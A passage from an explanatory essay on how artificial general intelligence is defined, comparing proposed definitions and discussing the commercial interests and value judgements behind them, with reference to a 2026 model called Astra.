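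| DeepMind's levels | Rank among skilled adults on non-physical tasks | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, with weaker results elsewhere | At many tasks; overall level unclear (inferred) | At some tasks (inferred) | A representative set of tasks with human scores |
| Eddy Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks a human can do | Conversation and expert-level problem solving | Yes, in their view | Their claim doesn't require it | Work that takes weeks and needs lasting memory |
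| Marcus and Brundage | Success on eight of ten varied tasks | Marcus knew of no successes at Astra's launch | Not shown | Not shown | Formal judging of Astra and later models |

New evidence can change the verdict a definition gives, though it can't settle which definition to adopt. In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Those based on learning efficiency did not, partly because the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition had scored 24% on private puzzles that people find easy. Three months after the paper, Astra scored 99.9% on a harder kind of test.

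### Whose definition?

If the verdict depends on the definition, it matters who chooses the definition. Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Their clearest example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, but the definition makes sense in a contract because an investor wants its rights to last until it has been paid. Stratechery's interviewer thought that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI by September 2026, which would remove one motive for arguing about the word.

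Huang has an obvious interest too. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), and Huang's post promised 400,000 more. TechSpot makes the charge in a headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. But insiders don't always say what their interests would predict. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Critics have something at stake as well, since Marcus has a public bet on the ten tasks.

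Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a more moderate criticism. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like health, it both describes and evaluates. To call a behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so any definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. They see nothing wrong with such judgements, but object to presenting them as technical findings and want more people to have a say in them.

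This seems right, but it doesn't make every definition equally suspect. Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, and a precise definition lets other people do so. OpenAI wrote its charter's definition, yet the best evidence suggests that Astra doesn't meet it, even though it might be convenient for OpenAI to say it does. Huang gave a test in March but left it out in September. The vague announcements served their makers better than the written definitions did, because nobody could show that the announcements were false.

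Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers complaints about vague definitions by saying that a vague boundary matters only once one is near it. A driver 200 kilometres from Paris doesn't need to know exactly where the suburbs begin. This was a good answer while machines fell short of almost every proposed definition, but it is much less reassuring now that Astra is near the boundary, meeting some of the definitions in the table and missing others. Irving's principle implies that the choice of definition has started to matter, along with the interests of the people who choose it.

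Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, even when they use the same definition. Many decisions can also be made without the term AGI. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI therefore restricted what the public version would do.
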